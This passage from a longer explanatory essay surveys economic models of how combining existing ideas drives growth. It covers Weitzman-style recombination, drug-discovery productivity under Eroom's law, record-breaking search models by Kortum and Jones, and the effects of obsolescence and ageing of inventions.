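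The choice depends on whether the next dollar would raise output more as capital or as research. If capital would raise it more, society does no research and builds up machines and buildings. If research would, society puts all its income into research and draws down its capital to consume. Once the two returns are equal, it invests in both so that they stay equal. The research share eventually settles at a constant, so Weitzman's fixed share is a reasonable approximation for a mature economy but a poor one for an economy in its early stages.

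Growth continues only if the long-run return on investment, r, is higher than the rate ρ at which people discount the future. The growth rate is then

g = (r − ρ)/σ

where σ measures how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living to one that is low now and high later. For the Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard textbook form, Tsur and Zemel derive

r = θα[(1 − α)Lπ′(0)/α]^(1 − α)

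where α is capital's share of income and θ is a constant for overall productivity. A higher cost per success means a lower π′(0), and therefore a lower return.

With r = 5%, ρ = 3%, σ = 1 and α = 1/3, growth is 2%. If the cost per success doubles, the return falls to 3.15% and growth to 0.15%. At 2.15 times the original cost, research no longer pays and growth stops. With fixed shares, doubling the cost would have cut growth only to 1.26%. Growth is more sensitive to the cost of testing when people choose how much to invest, because they invest less when the return is poor. With these values, long-run growth stays within the range of US sub-periods, 1.76% to 2.5%, only if the cost per success, divided by population, stays within a band of about 25%. That makes 150 years of steady growth harder to explain by a constant cost of testing.

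The optimal spending shares are also odd. The optimal share of income is (1 − α)g/r for research and αg/r for capital, which here come to 27% and 13%. No rich country spends close to 27% of its income on formal research. Spending on education and trying things out at work might make up some of the gap, or countries may do far less research than would be best for them.

Meeting the condition r > ρ doesn't guarantee growth. For a given stock of ideas, there can be a minimum amount of capital below which sustained research is never worthwhile and the economy stagnates. Tsur and Zemel suggest that outside capital could start growth in a country that meets the condition but has too little capital. A country that fails the condition, perhaps because of corruption or weak property rights, would have to change its institutions first.

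Marchese and colleagues replace the government's research programme with competing firms that sell patents. Each firm ignores the new hybrids that its inventions give other firms to work on, so firms together do too little research. But this neglected benefit shrinks as hybrids become abundant, because an extra hybrid is worth almost nothing to people who can't afford to test the ones they have. In the long run the economy grows at the efficient rate, whatever the government does about patents.

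### Cheaper screening and dearer drugs

Drug discovery is close to a natural experiment in cheaper testing. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, describes it as systematically varying and recombining known chemical structures. Chemists developed combinatorial chemistry, which joins building blocks in many ways to produce large collections of compounds. In high-throughput screening, robots test these collections for an effect on a chosen biological target. If the cost of making and screening compounds had been the main limit, new drugs should have become much cheaper.

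New drugs have become far more expensive to develop. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The cost per drug therefore doubled about every nine years. Over the same period, screening, DNA sequencing and other research tools came into wide use or became orders of magnitude cheaper. In 2012 Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. By 2010 companies were spending an average of $2.17 billion on research for each new drug, including the cost of failures, according to *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

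The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals had long varied between 20 and 30 but have since roughly doubled, and drugs per dollar have risen too. But Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall. The newer drugs also have fewer eligible patients on average, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

The drug industry meets Weitzman's condition that possible combinations be abundant. Scannell considers the number of compounds chemists could make to be practically infinite, and finds plenty of biological targets that no drug yet exploits. But the cost per success was far from constant. The research budget grew enormously while the number of new drugs each year stayed about the same, whereas in the model that number would rise with the budget.

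The reason may be that screening is only one stage of testing. Suppose finding a candidate drug costs $20 million, testing it in people costs $180 million, and one candidate in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $2 billion. Making it free to find candidates lowers this only to $1.8 billion, while doubling the success rate lowers it to $1 billion. Cheap screening can even raise the cost per approved drug. If companies use it to send weaker candidates into human trials, and only one in 12 then succeeds, each approved drug costs $2.16 billion even if finding candidates is free.

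According to Scannell, the main constraint on drug discovery is the quality of the animal, cell and computer models that researchers use, between screening and human trials, to predict whether a drug will work in patients. He argues that a model that ranks candidates correctly generally helps more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted well and led to good drugs, but models of Alzheimer's disease and advanced solid cancers predict poorly. Even so, around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on models that Scannell says nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

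The recovery since 2010 fits this explanation. Genetics has made it easier to build good models of rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and much of the improvement has been in rare diseases. Companies have less reason to invest in better models than in new compounds, though. They can patent a compound, but once a model has led to a treatment that works in patients, competitors can pursue the same mechanism without having paid for the model.

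A lot changed in drug discovery besides the price of screening. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s tried drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and giving up those methods probably slowed research. We therefore can't tell from the fall in productivity how much of the cost comes from poor models. Still, making the early stages of testing far cheaper was not enough to make new drugs cheaper.

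Past success has also made new drugs harder to develop. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to around a tenth of what it was, and the drug works as well as before. Cheap generic versions made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. A new drug has to be better than these generics to be worth its price, so companies have moved towards diseases that earlier research failed to treat. Scannell points out that this can happen even if new ideas are as easy to find as ever. In Weitzman's model, every success counts as a new ingredient, however good the existing ones are, but a new blood-pressure drug has to be better than the best ones already on the market.

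## Fishing out: drawing ideas from a fixed distribution

A new crop variety is useful only if it yields more than the one farmers already grow. As the best variety improves, fewer of the untried ones can beat it, so breeders must test more plants for each success. *Fishing out* means that further improvements get rarer because people have already found the easier ones. In search models, each evaluated idea is a *draw*, a random sample from a distribution of productivities. Only frontier productivity (Z) counts, which here means the productivity of the best draw so far.

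### Testing sugarcane

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) developed a search model from the history of sugarcane breeding. A station in Barbados began work on seedlings from random crossings in 1880. It released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it started a second programme, which chose parent plants for particular traits. The first five successful varieties from this programme took 1,800 seedlings each, and the next nine took 2,700 each. Over the same decade, the old programme took 13,000 seedlings per success.

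In the model, researchers run a number of trials in each period and adopt the best result if it beats the current yield. Evenson and Kislev illustrate this with an exponential distribution. If the average draw is 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x), and the expected best of n trials is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, so the hundredth trial adds only a hundredth of an average draw. When the current yield is y, one more trial raises the yield by e^(−y) on average.

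Research eventually stops being worth its cost. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent gain is worth 20 times its yearly value, so a trial that costs 0.01 is worthwhile only while 20e^(−y) is more than 0.01. That holds until y reaches 7.6, when one trial in 2,000 would succeed. Halving the cost of a trial restarts research, but only until y reaches 8.3, a one-time gain of 9%. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, cheaper trials raise the growth rate permanently.

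In Evenson and Kislev's model, growth continues because basic research shifts the whole distribution upwards. If basic research raises every yield in the distribution by the same amount each year, the yield in use eventually rises by that amount each year too. The number of trials then affects only the gap between basic knowledge and practice. The model explains why applied research runs out of improvements, but it takes basic research, the source of long-run growth, as given.

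### The chance of beating the record

Successes get rarer at a rate that doesn't depend on the distribution. Let K be the cumulative number of draws (in the previous section it stood for capital). If the draws are independent, each of the first K is equally likely to be the best, so draw number K sets a record with probability 1/K. The expected number of records after K draws is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, or about ln K + 0.577 (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017, *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*). The first thousand draws bring 7.5 records on average, and the next 999,000 bring only 6.9 more.

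Jones uses a related result about how good the record is. Let F̄(x) be the chance that a single draw exceeds x. All K draws are below x with probability

Pr(Z ≤ x) = (1 − F̄(x))^K

Now choose x so that F̄(x) = m/K for some number m. Since F̄ falls as x rises, Z is at most x exactly when F̄(Z) is at least m/K. Therefore

Pr(K × F̄(Z) ≥ m) = (1 − m/K)^K

which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. So K × F̄(Z) settles into a fixed distribution with an average of 1. The number of draws keeps growing, the chance of beating the record keeps shrinking, and their product stays around 1. After K draws, the next one has a chance of about 1/K of beating the record, whatever distribution it comes from.

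The Barbados figures show a much milder decline. The second programme's first five successes took 9,000 seedlings, and the next nine took another 24,300. If each success had needed to beat every earlier seedling from a fixed distribution, the second batch would have produced about 1.3 successes (ln(33,300/9,000)) instead of nine. One fixed distribution greatly exaggerates how fast successes became rare, perhaps because a commercial variety needs to be the best only for a particular soil or climate. The breeders may also have become better at choosing parents.

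The theorem leads directly to a formula for growth. Let η(Z) be the percentage by which the tail probability F̄ falls when Z rises by 1%. Since K × F̄(Z) stays around 1, a 1% rise in Z takes about η(Z)% more draws. Hence

growth rate of Z = growth rate of K / η(Z)

Whether growth is steady depends on how fast the draws accumulate and on how η changes as Z rises.

### Kortum's model: a thick tail and more researchers

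In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum sought to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades in which research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw from a pool of possible production techniques, and improvements become harder to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, the number of draws eventually grows by 4% too, but the chance that each one sets a record falls by 4%. The number of records per year, each of which Kortum treats as a patent, therefore stays constant.

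A constant number of records gives exponential growth only if the average record is always the same percentage improvement. An earlier version of the model, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, shows that this requires a *Pareto tail*, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x:

F̄(x) = x^(−β)

A higher β means a thinner tail. If a draw beats the old record Z, the chance that it is more than y times as good is (yZ)^(−β)/Z^(−β), or y^(−β). Z drops out, so the percentage gain from a new record does not depend on the level of technology. Kortum proves that no other distribution has this property.

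Setting K × Z^(−β) equal to 1 gives Z = K^(1/β), and so

growth rate of Z = growth rate of K / β

If β = 2 and the number of draws grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by 2% a year. Each product gets a new record about once every 25 years, and half of these records beat the previous one by more than 41%.

Combinations play no part in Kortum's model, so it has no combinatorial explosion to prevent. The number of draws depends on the number of researchers, not on how many ingredients they have. Growth is exponential at any value of β, an advantage over theories that need one exact exponent. But if the number of researchers stays constant, K grows only linearly and the growth rate falls towards zero.

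If draws grew as fast as research employment, about 4.5% a year, β would have to be a little over 2 for research to account for 2% growth. But Kortum reports that econometric estimates of 1/β are generally below 0.1, which puts β above 10. With β that high, he finds that industrial research explains only 10–20% of productivity growth. Other kinds of research, or learning at work, would have to account for the rest.

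To fit the record, the tail must be thick, but it doesn't have to be exactly Pareto. Suppose people had already evaluated e^20 ideas, about 500 million, and K then grew by 4% a year for 150 years. With exponential draws, productivity would rise by only 30% in total, whereas US output per person rose about 17-fold between 1870 and 2014. With lognormal draws, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, growth that started at 2% a year would still be about 1.7% at the end, a difference few economists would notice in the data.

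Direct evidence on the tail is mixed. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reports that the values of new drugs fit a power law with an exponent of about 2/3, a tail so thick that the average isn't finite. But in a sample of about 800 high-value patents, a lognormal distribution fitted better, and tests strongly rejected a power law for the sample as a whole. Kortum also points out that such data measure what an invention is worth to its owner. His model concerns how much an invention improves on existing technology, which could have a different distribution.

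### Jones's model: a thin tail and 2^N draws

Jones asked in 2023 why combinations were missing from models like Kortum's, and whether growth really needed a Pareto tail. He changed two assumptions. Draws come from a distribution with a *thin tail*, such as the normal or exponential, whose chance of exceeding x falls much faster than any power of x. And people evaluate every combination of N ingredients, so K = 2^N. (This includes the N + 1 sets with fewer than two members, which make no difference.)

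For an exponential distribution with an average draw of 1/θ, F̄(x) = e^(−θx). Setting K × e^(−θZ) equal to 1 gives

Z = ln K / θ = N ln 2 / θ

Each new ingredient doubles the number of draws, which raises the expected value of the best one by 0.69 times the average draw. Productivity is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients, N, even though the number of combinations is 2^N. If N grows by 2% a year, so does productivity.

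The table gives the expected value of the best of K draws. The exponential and Pareto distributions both have a mean of 1, and the normal column shows standard deviations above the mean.

| Number of draws | Exponential | Normal | Pareto with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 4.9 | 886 |
| 2^100 (about 10^30) | 69.9 | 11.5 | 10^15 |
| 2^200 (about 10^60) | 139.2 | 16.5 | 10^30 |

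Going from 100 ingredients to 200 doubles the best draw from an exponential distribution and multiplies the best draw from a normal distribution by about 1.4. It multiplies the best draw from a Pareto distribution by 10^15. The Pareto tail that produces steady growth in Kortum's model is therefore far too thick to do so once people can evaluate every combination.

N itself must not explode either. In Jones's model researchers add the ingredients, and N grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. In the TAP equation, by contrast, successful combinations become ingredients themselves. Jones doesn't work out that case, but the record-breaking theorem suggests that growth would be fast but still only exponential. Each new ingredient doubles K, which brings an average of ln 2, or about 0.69, new records for each type of product. With ten types of product, and with every record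 becoming an ingredient, each ingredient would lead to about seven more in the next round.

Fishing out gives a reason for the hit rate to fall as fast as N/2^N, which a theory based on useless combinations does not. A combination that would have succeeded earlier no longer counts once a better one exists. The argument fails if the number of product types grows with N, because each new ingredient then leads to more records than the last.

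### Which tails give steady growth

Jones worked out how the best of 2^N draws grows for several distributions. In the table below, N grows at a constant rate g. The last two columns show how much Z rises when N grows by 2%, first from 1,000 ingredients and then from 2,000.

| Distribution | Best of K draws grows with | Best of 2^N draws grows with | Growth rate of Z | N from 1,000 to 1,020 | N from 2,000 to 2,040 |
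|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log K | N | g | 2% | 2% |
| Weibull | (log K)^(1/δ) | N^(1/δ) | g/δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Normal | √(log K) | √N | g/2 | 1% | 1% |
| Lognormal | e^√(log K) | e^√N | Rises with √N | 45% | 69% |
| Gompertz | log(log K) | log N | Falls towards zero | 0.30% | 0.27% |
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | 2^(N/β) | Rises with N | 1,024 times | About a million times |

The figures use δ = 4 for the Weibull distribution, which has the tail e^(−x^δ), β = 2 for the Pareto distribution, and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm of the lognormal variable. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to describe human lifespans, has a tail so thin that productivity rises by about the same absolute amount each year, so a growth rate that started at 2% would fall to 0.5% after 150 years.

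With lognormal or Pareto draws, growth keeps accelerating. This is as hard to reconcile with the record of steady growth as a finite-time blow-up would be, even though N and Z stay finite at every date. With 1,000 ingredients and a Pareto tail, adding 20 more multiplies the number of combinations by about a million and productivity by about a thousand.

Jones proves that combinatorial draws from an unbounded distribution give exponential growth if and only if η(Z) eventually rises as a power of Z. The growth rate is then g divided by that power. The exponential, normal, Weibull, gamma and logistic distributions all meet this condition. The lognormal fails it because its η rises too slowly, as the logarithm of Z, and the Gompertz fails because its η rises too fast. Steady growth is therefore possible with many distributions, and δ can take any positive value. In some fields, though, physical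 limits imply that there is a best possible idea. The draws then have an upper bound, and growth ends however fast N rises.

The result also depends on allowing combinations of any size. More than half of the subsets of 1,000 ingredients have at least 500 members. If people could combine at most ten ingredients, K would grow roughly as N^10, and log K only as 10 log N. Draws from an exponential distribution would then give linear growth, while draws from a Pareto distribution would give steady growth at a rate of 10g/β. Jones's examples suggest that combinations have been getting larger. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press, while the most advanced chipmaking machines use inputs from 5,000 suppliers. For his result to hold, combinations must keep growing roughly in proportion to N.

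We can't infer the tail of the distribution from steady growth alone, because different distributions can produce the same growth rate from very different numbers of draws. Jones shows that even a constant number of draws per year can give exponential growth, if the logarithm of productivity has a Pareto tail with an exponent of exactly 1. He doesn't consider that case realistic, partly because it implies far more inequality between firms than exists. In another model he cites, Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar add one good per period, so the number of possible combinations, 2^N, grows exponentially, and they get steady growth with a Pareto tail. Choosing a distribution to fit the growth record is circular, just as choosing a falling hit rate to fit it is.

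### Do combinations matter for growth?

In both Kortum's and Jones's models, the chance that a new idea beats the record falls as 1/K, where K is the number of ideas already drawn. In Kortum's model, a world with a million ingredients grows no faster than one with a hundred if both have the same number of researchers at every date. Exponential growth in Jones's model depends on researchers evaluating ever more combinations. If each researcher evaluated a fixed number of ideas, the thin tail would make growth linear.

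The models also differ in the size of a typical improvement. Records in Kortum's model are large on average, so a constant number per year is enough for steady growth, while those in Jones's model get smaller in percentage terms, so their number must grow exponentially. Counts of patents and publications can help distinguish the two models.

Drug research supports Jones on the importance of combinations. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, small clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way, and only 13% introduced a new group. In the model Teng fitted to these data, growth without recombination would be 80% lower at first and eventually fall to zero. These results don't show whether the quality of drugs has a thin tail, and they come from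 one class of drugs.

### Similar combinations

Both models assume that draws are independent, but real combinations are often correlated. For example, two alloys that share nine of their ten components will probably have similar properties. Jones leaves this problem to later work but expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly, because a block of similar combinations then acts like a single draw. If each block has about a thousand members, there are 2^N/1,000 independent draws, or about 2^(N−10). That is equivalent to having ten fewer ingredients, which doesn't affect long-run growth.

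Statistical theory supports him when correlation is weak. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) explain in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* that the best of many weakly correlated draws behaves like the best of independent ones, but that there are few exact results for strong correlation. Godrèche and colleagues show how much difference strong correlation can make using random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A million steps set about 1,100 records on average, compared with 14 for a million independent draws.

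Combinations don't form a random walk, and a simple example suggests that even strong correlation need not affect growth much. In this example, each ingredient improves or worsens every combination by its own fixed amount. This is Kauffman's landscape with a single peak, the opposite extreme from independent draws. The best combination contains all the ingredients that help and none that harm. If the effects follow a normal distribution, it is about 0.8√N standard deviations better than the average combination, compared with about 1.2√N for independent normal draws. Correlation lowers the level by about a third, but both figures grow in proportion to √N, so the growth rate is the same. If the standard deviation instead rises because new ingredients have effects as large as the old ones, the best combination improves in proportion to N, which also gives steady growth.

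### Evaluating 2^N combinations

Jones's model assumes people learn how good every combination is. A hundred ingredients can be combined in 1.3 × 10^30 ways. At a millionth of a cent each, testing them all would cost about 600 million years of US output at its 2020 level. If every test costs money, as in Weitzman's model, an exponentially growing budget pays for only an exponentially growing number of tests. Productivity would then rise linearly if the distribution of ideas has an exponential tail.

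Jones has three replies. First, his model predicts that the number of valuable new ideas grows exponentially, and the numbers of patents and publications have grown roughly exponentially. Second, people may be able to dismiss bad combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. Only the truly new ideas would then take time, and in the simplest version of his model the number of those per researcher is constant. Third, research teams have grown and patents now combine more technologies, perhaps because evaluating the best combinations takes more people.

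The first and last replies are weak. Patents could grow for many reasons even if people evaluated only a tiny share of combinations, and no plausible growth in teams could keep up with a number of combinations that doubles with each new ingredient. The comparison with chess is more persuasive, but it conflicts with the assumption of independent draws. Grandmasters can ignore most moves because similar positions tend to have similar values. If the quality of each combination were unrelated to that of every other, experience with some would not help anyone judge the rest, and finding the best would require trying them all.

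Jones's result is easier to believe without the assumption that each combination's value is independent of the others. If each ingredient instead has a fixed effect, people can find the best combination by testing ingredients one at a time. A hundred ingredients then take about a hundred tests instead of 10^30, and productivity still grows at a steady rate if the number of ingredients, N, does. In this extreme case, progress comes from finding good ingredients, so the number of combinations doesn't matter. Real technologies probably fall between fixed effects and full independence, with enough regularity to guide a search but enough interaction between parts to make the outcome uncertain.

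People also don't need to consider every combination. With exponential draws, Jones's growth rate stays the same as long as the logarithm of the number they effectively consider rises in proportion to N. If they considered only the square root of the total (about 10^15 combinations for 100 ingredients), productivity would be half as high but would grow just as fast. Even 10^15 is more than anyone could test one by one, so the model still requires people to rule out whole classes of combinations at once.

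### A distribution that moves

A fixed distribution implies that researchers keep drawing ideas that are far out of date. The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* objects that researchers learn from progress and direct their search towards more advanced technologies. Kortum's 1997 model also allows the distribution to improve as people do more research. In the note's version, the worst possible draw is always a fixed fraction of the current best, so the chance of an improvement never falls. If that fraction is a half and β = 2, one draw in four succeeds, and the average success doubles productivity. One draw per product every 12.5 years is then enough for 2% annual growth without adding researchers.

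When the distribution keeps up with the frontier in this way, there is no fishing out, and growth is proportional to the number of researchers. The sixfold rise in US research employment should then have raised the growth rate sixfold, but it didn't. A distribution that moves more slowly than the frontier fits the record, and would also help explain why successes in Barbados became rare so slowly.

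Jones defends the fixed distribution by treating it as the set of all technologies that could ever exist. Even with a fixed distribution, smartphones had to come after telephones and semiconductors because they needed both as ingredients. This explains the order of inventions but not why some ingredients improve whatever people combine them with. In his model, a combination that includes the transistor is no more promising than one that includes the vacuum tube.

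Other work suggests that what goes into an idea does matter. In *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, Buera and Oberfield (2020) model new ideas as combining with insights from other industries or countries. They give conditions under which each country's frontier of knowledge converges to a Fréchet distribution, which has a Pareto tail. Teng found that, among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new functional group attracted more citations and a larger stock-market response than those that recombined known groups. New ingredients therefore seem to lead to better draws, at least in the drug market.

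### Shrinking markups

A thin tail also makes research less profitable over time. If firms compete on price, the maker of the best product can charge a markup only as large as its product's lead over the second best. With exponential draws, the expected gap between the two stays equal to one average draw while the best keeps improving, so the gap shrinks as a share of the best, from about 1.4% with 100 ingredients to 0.7% with 200. Over 150 years of 2% growth, a markup of 20% would shrink to about 1%. With a Pareto tail, the ratio between the best and the second best has the same distribution however good the best becomes, so markups don't shrink.

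Jones accepts that growth would decline in such a market, because innovation would pay less and less. He also notes that productivity differences between products would disappear in the long run, so his model needs another explanation for the differences that exist. He argues that the problem is how the market rewards innovation, not the supply of ideas. He shows that with an optimal division of people between research and production, the share in research would settle at a constant and growth would be exponential. He therefore calls for a richer theory of markups.

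That reply shows that steady growth is possible with a thin tail. It doesn't explain the US record, since American firms do much of their research for profit and have kept doing it for generations. Patents on ingredients, which Jones's model doesn't include, might keep that research profitable. If the best and second-best products both contained the same patented ingredient, its owner could keep the second best off the market and charge a larger markup on the best.

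## Obsolescence: old inventions drop out of use

Most of the models so far let ingredients accumulate forever, but some inventions fall out of use. Steel and colleagues give the example of the car, which put an end to carriages and harness shops. If inventors stopped building on old inventions about as fast as new ones arrived, the stock of usable ingredients might stay small enough to keep growth moderate. This loss of ingredients, called *obsolescence*, could depend on time, with each invention equally likely to drop out in any year, or on how many newer inventions have appeared.

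### Losing a constant share each year

Suppose a fraction μ of inventions drops out each year. The pairwise equation becomes

dN/dt = pN² − μN

When N inventions are in use, new ones arrive at rate pN² and old ones drop out at rate μN, so the two rates balance at N = μ/p. A smaller stock shrinks to nothing, while a larger one grows at a proportional rate, pN − μ, that keeps rising until N reaches infinity.

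For a given starting growth rate, losses make the blow-up come sooner. If 3% of inventions drop out each year, new ones must arrive at 5% a year to produce 2% growth. The arrival rate then rises with N while the loss rate stays at 3%, so N becomes infinite in about year 31, compared with year 50 without losses. A constant loss rate therefore makes steady 2% growth even harder to explain.

The TAP equation has a similar balance point. Cortês and colleagues give the critical loss rate as

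μ = α(2^N − N − 1)/N

where α is the hit rate and N is the starting number of items. With two items and a hit rate of 0.01, the critical rate is 0.005. In the table below, blow-up again means a total of more than ten billion.

| Loss rate per step | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | Never: the items die out |

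Setting the loss rate ten times closer to the critical value delays the explosion by only about 180 steps, because any gap between the total and its balance point widens by about 1.3% per step. The total barely changes during the wait, so the result is still stagnation followed by an explosion, not exponential growth. With ten items instead of two, the critical rate is above 1, so no possible loss rate can prevent the explosion.

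Steel and colleagues proved a general version of this result for their model, in which discoveries and losses happen at random. With probability 1, the number of items either falls to zero or reaches infinity, and the expected time until this happens is finite. When there are few items, there is always some chance that they all disappear before a new one arrives. When there are many, new items arrive so much faster than old ones leave that the number always has some chance of exploding immediately. Since at least one of these outcomes is always possible, the number can't stay finite and above zero forever. The theorem also covers loss rates that change over time, as long as they stay below some ceiling.

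They ran ten simulations, each starting with ten items and a loss rate of 0.01. Seven exploded and three died out. A run could do either until it reached about 100 items, after which it soon exploded. They also derive a bound showing that halving the loss rate would have cut the chance of dying out to less than one in 1,000. An economy with many thousands of inventions is far past the stage at which a constant rate of loss could hold back its growth.

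The number of inventions can explode even when old ones drop out of use very quickly. *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (Sood, Mathieu and colleagues, 2010) models each new invention as pairing once with every existing one, and each pair as producing p further inventions on average. In the extreme case, every invention disappears after one generation, so S inventions are followed by about pS². If p is 0.01, a generation of 200 inventions leads to 400, then 1,600, then 25,600, while 50 lead to 25, then about 6, then usually none.

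Sood and colleagues showed that chance removes the sharp threshold these averages suggest at 1/p, or 100 inventions. Even a single invention has some probability of starting a process that survives, and surviving processes eventually grow faster than exponentially. The probability is tiny when p is small. Without any obsolescence, it is roughly e^(−0.89/p), or very roughly one in 10^39 when p is 1%. Obsolescence mainly affects how surviving processes reach faster-than-exponential growth. They build up to it steadily if the share of old inventions lost per generation is below about 2.6p, but above that they can get stuck at a low level until a lucky burst of inventions.

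In some models, gains and losses can balance over a range of values. Complexity Science Hub's *A ‘Speed Limit’ for Innovation* (2025) describes a model by Edward Lee and Ernesto Ortega-Díaz in which innovation adds possibilities at one edge of a network while obsolescence removes outdated ones at the other. The network can grow without limit, collapse or stay in balance. The range of values that allows balance narrows as the network becomes more connected, and Lee considers technology highly connected because many paths can lead to the same invention. A balance between gains and losses would explain a constant stock of possibilities, but not one that grows by 2% a year.

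### Ageing as newer inventions pile up

To cancel the explosion in the pairwise equation, the loss rate would have to rise along with N. That could happen if newer inventions are what make old ones obsolete. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, measure an invention's age by the number of inventions that came after it. An invention of age a is less likely to go into a new combination than a brand-new one, by a factor of a^(−γ), where γ is the speed of ageing. Adding up these factors gives an effective stock of ingredients. For γ below 1 it is

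E = ∫₀^N a^(−γ) da = N^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

If inventors combine k ingredients at a time, new inventions arrive in proportion to E^k, so

dN/dt ∝ N^((1−γ)k)

Here k is the number of ingredients in a combination, not the exponent in von Foerster's equation. N reaches infinity in a finite time if (1 − γ)k is above 1, and grows more slowly than exponentially if (1 − γ)k is below 1. Growth is exponential only when k = 1/(1 − γ).

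For pairs, the boundary is at γ = 1/2. At that value, a million inventions count only as much as 2,000 new ones. Quadrupling N doubles the effective stock, which quadruples the number of effective pairs, so new inventions arrive at a rate proportional to N. The next table shows what happens at other speeds of ageing if growth starts at 2% a year.

| Speed of ageing (γ) | Growth after 150 years | Long run |
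|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Infinite in year 50 |
| 0.4 | 5.0% | Infinite in year 250 |
| 0.45 | 2.9% | Infinite in year 500 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | Stays at 2% |
| 0.55 | 1.5% | Falls towards zero |
| 0.6 | 1.3% | Falls towards zero |

For pairs, growth would look steady in the US record only if γ were between about 0.45 and 0.55. For combinations of ten ingredients, the range is only 0.89 to 0.91. If combinations have been getting larger, as Jones's examples suggest, ageing must have sped up to keep growth steady. Moving from pairs to sets of three while γ stays at 0.5 would turn exponential growth into a blow-up after 100 years. Solé and colleagues aimed to find out when a singularity is possible, not to fit data, and they give no reason why γ should be on the boundary.

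Solé and colleagues also consider faster ageing, in which an invention's usefulness falls exponentially, as e^(−γa). The effective stock is then (1 − e^(−γN))/γ. While N is small, this is close to N, so growth follows the explosive pairwise equation. As N grows, the effective stock levels off at 1/γ, and new inventions arrive at a constant rate. In their example, an invention loses half its usefulness once about 350,000 newer ones exist.

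| Inventions (N) | Effective stock | New inventions per unit of time | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,975 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 50,000 | 47,600 | 1,800 | 3.6% |
| 500,000 | 316,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 200,000 | 4.0% |
| 50 million | 500,000 | 200,000 | 0.4% |

Without ageing, N would become infinite at time 250. Ageing causes growth to peak at about 16% and then fall, to 2% when N reaches 10 million and to 1% after another 50 time units. Solé and colleagues use the term "black hole" for the growing mass of inventions that are too old to combine with anything new.

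Exponential ageing prevents an explosion for any γ above zero, however many ingredients people combine, because the effective stock levels off and so does the number of possible combinations. But the number of inventions ends up growing linearly. The same happens with a^(−γ) ageing when γ is above 1, because the effective stock levels off too.

### Products and knowledge

A product can go out of use and still contribute to new inventions. The car replaced the carriage but kept its wheels, axles and springs. Lee, Kempes and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of innovation and obsolescence*, point out that a product can also stay in use without contributing much to innovation. Nails, for example, are everywhere but may contribute little to it now. They write that obsolescence has no agreed definition and that researchers have studied it much less than innovation. They distinguish inventions that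 people forget from those that become unpopular. People forgot how to make Roman cement and Damascus steel, whereas vinyl records became unpopular and later came back.

Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, measured the two kinds of loss separately. They used the market values and patents of 567 large US firms between 1965 and 1981 to estimate how fast products lose value to newer ones. A firm that invented nothing lost about 4% of its value a year relative to its industry, and a drug firm lost about 25%. Yet most of the new anti-allergic drugs that Teng studied combined known functional groups, so products can lose their value quickly in a field that keeps using the same ingredients.

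Caballero and Jaffe traced the citations in about 12,600 US patents back to 1900. They estimate that ideas lost about 3% of their usefulness to inventors each year at the start of the century and 10–12% by 1990. Making ideas age with the number of newer ideas instead of with time reduced their model's squared errors by about 30%. Research papers show a similar pattern. In *Attention decay in science* (2015), Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues found that citations to a paper now take fewer years to fall for good below half their peak, but that the number of papers published in the field during that time has stayed roughly constant. They attribute this to scientists' limited capacity to keep up with the literature. Both results support Solé and colleagues' way of measuring age.

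Citations also suggest that ageing is fast enough to prevent an explosion. Higham, Governale and colleagues (2016), in *Fame and Obsolescence*, followed US patents granted in 1998 for about ten years. After adjusting for the growing number of patents, they found that the citation rate eventually fell exponentially, by 15–18% a year. Csárdi, Strandburg and colleagues, in *Modeling innovation by a kinetic description of the patent citation system*, used over two million patents and found a slower decline, with γ at about 1.6. They found that inventors still cite some very old patents and can return to patents that nobody has cited for years. But because γ is above 1, the effective stock would still level off.

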